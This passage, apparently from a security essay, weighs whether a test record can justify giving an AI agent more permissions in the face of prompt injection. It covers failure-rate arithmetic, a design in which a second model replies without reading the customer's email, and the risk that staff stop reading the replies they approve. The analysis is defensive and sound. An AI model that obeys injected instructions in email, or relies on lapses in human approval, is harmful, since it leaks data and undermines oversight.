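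The disagreement is over whether a good record can justify giving a model a permission it would not otherwise get. Advocates of strict limits do not rule this out permanently. nccdavid writes about language models "in their current state", Beurer-Kellner and colleagues write about the current class of models, and Meta intends its rule to last until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections. None of them gives a rate that would count as reliable.

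The acceptable failure rate depends on the damage a failure would do. Suppose the company would accept one leak from the contracts folder in a hundred years. At two hostile messages a day, that is one leak per 73,000 hostile messages. To show this with 95% confidence, the company would need about 219,000 independent trials without a failure (3 × 73,000), and the result would cover only attacks like the ones in the test. No realistic record can justify relying on the model to protect that folder, so the company should assume that the model will fail there.

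In the fixed-list design, the second model writes replies without seeing the customer's email, which makes them safe but often stiff and incomplete. Letting it read the email would improve the replies but would also let a stranger influence the wording. If the model can reach only that customer's records and the reply can go only to that customer, the worst result is a false promise or an embarrassing sentence. The company can run a few hundred trials to find out whether that happens often enough to matter, and a good result is a sound reason to let the model read the email.

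NCC Group recommends that most applications ask for confirmation before an agent changes anything. The company would have to depart from this advice by not requiring approval of each reply. At a hundred routine replies a day, staff would probably start approving them without reading them, a danger that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also mention. With a good record and the narrow permissions above, the company can reasonably let the model send those replies without approval and save its staff's attention for the riskier ones.
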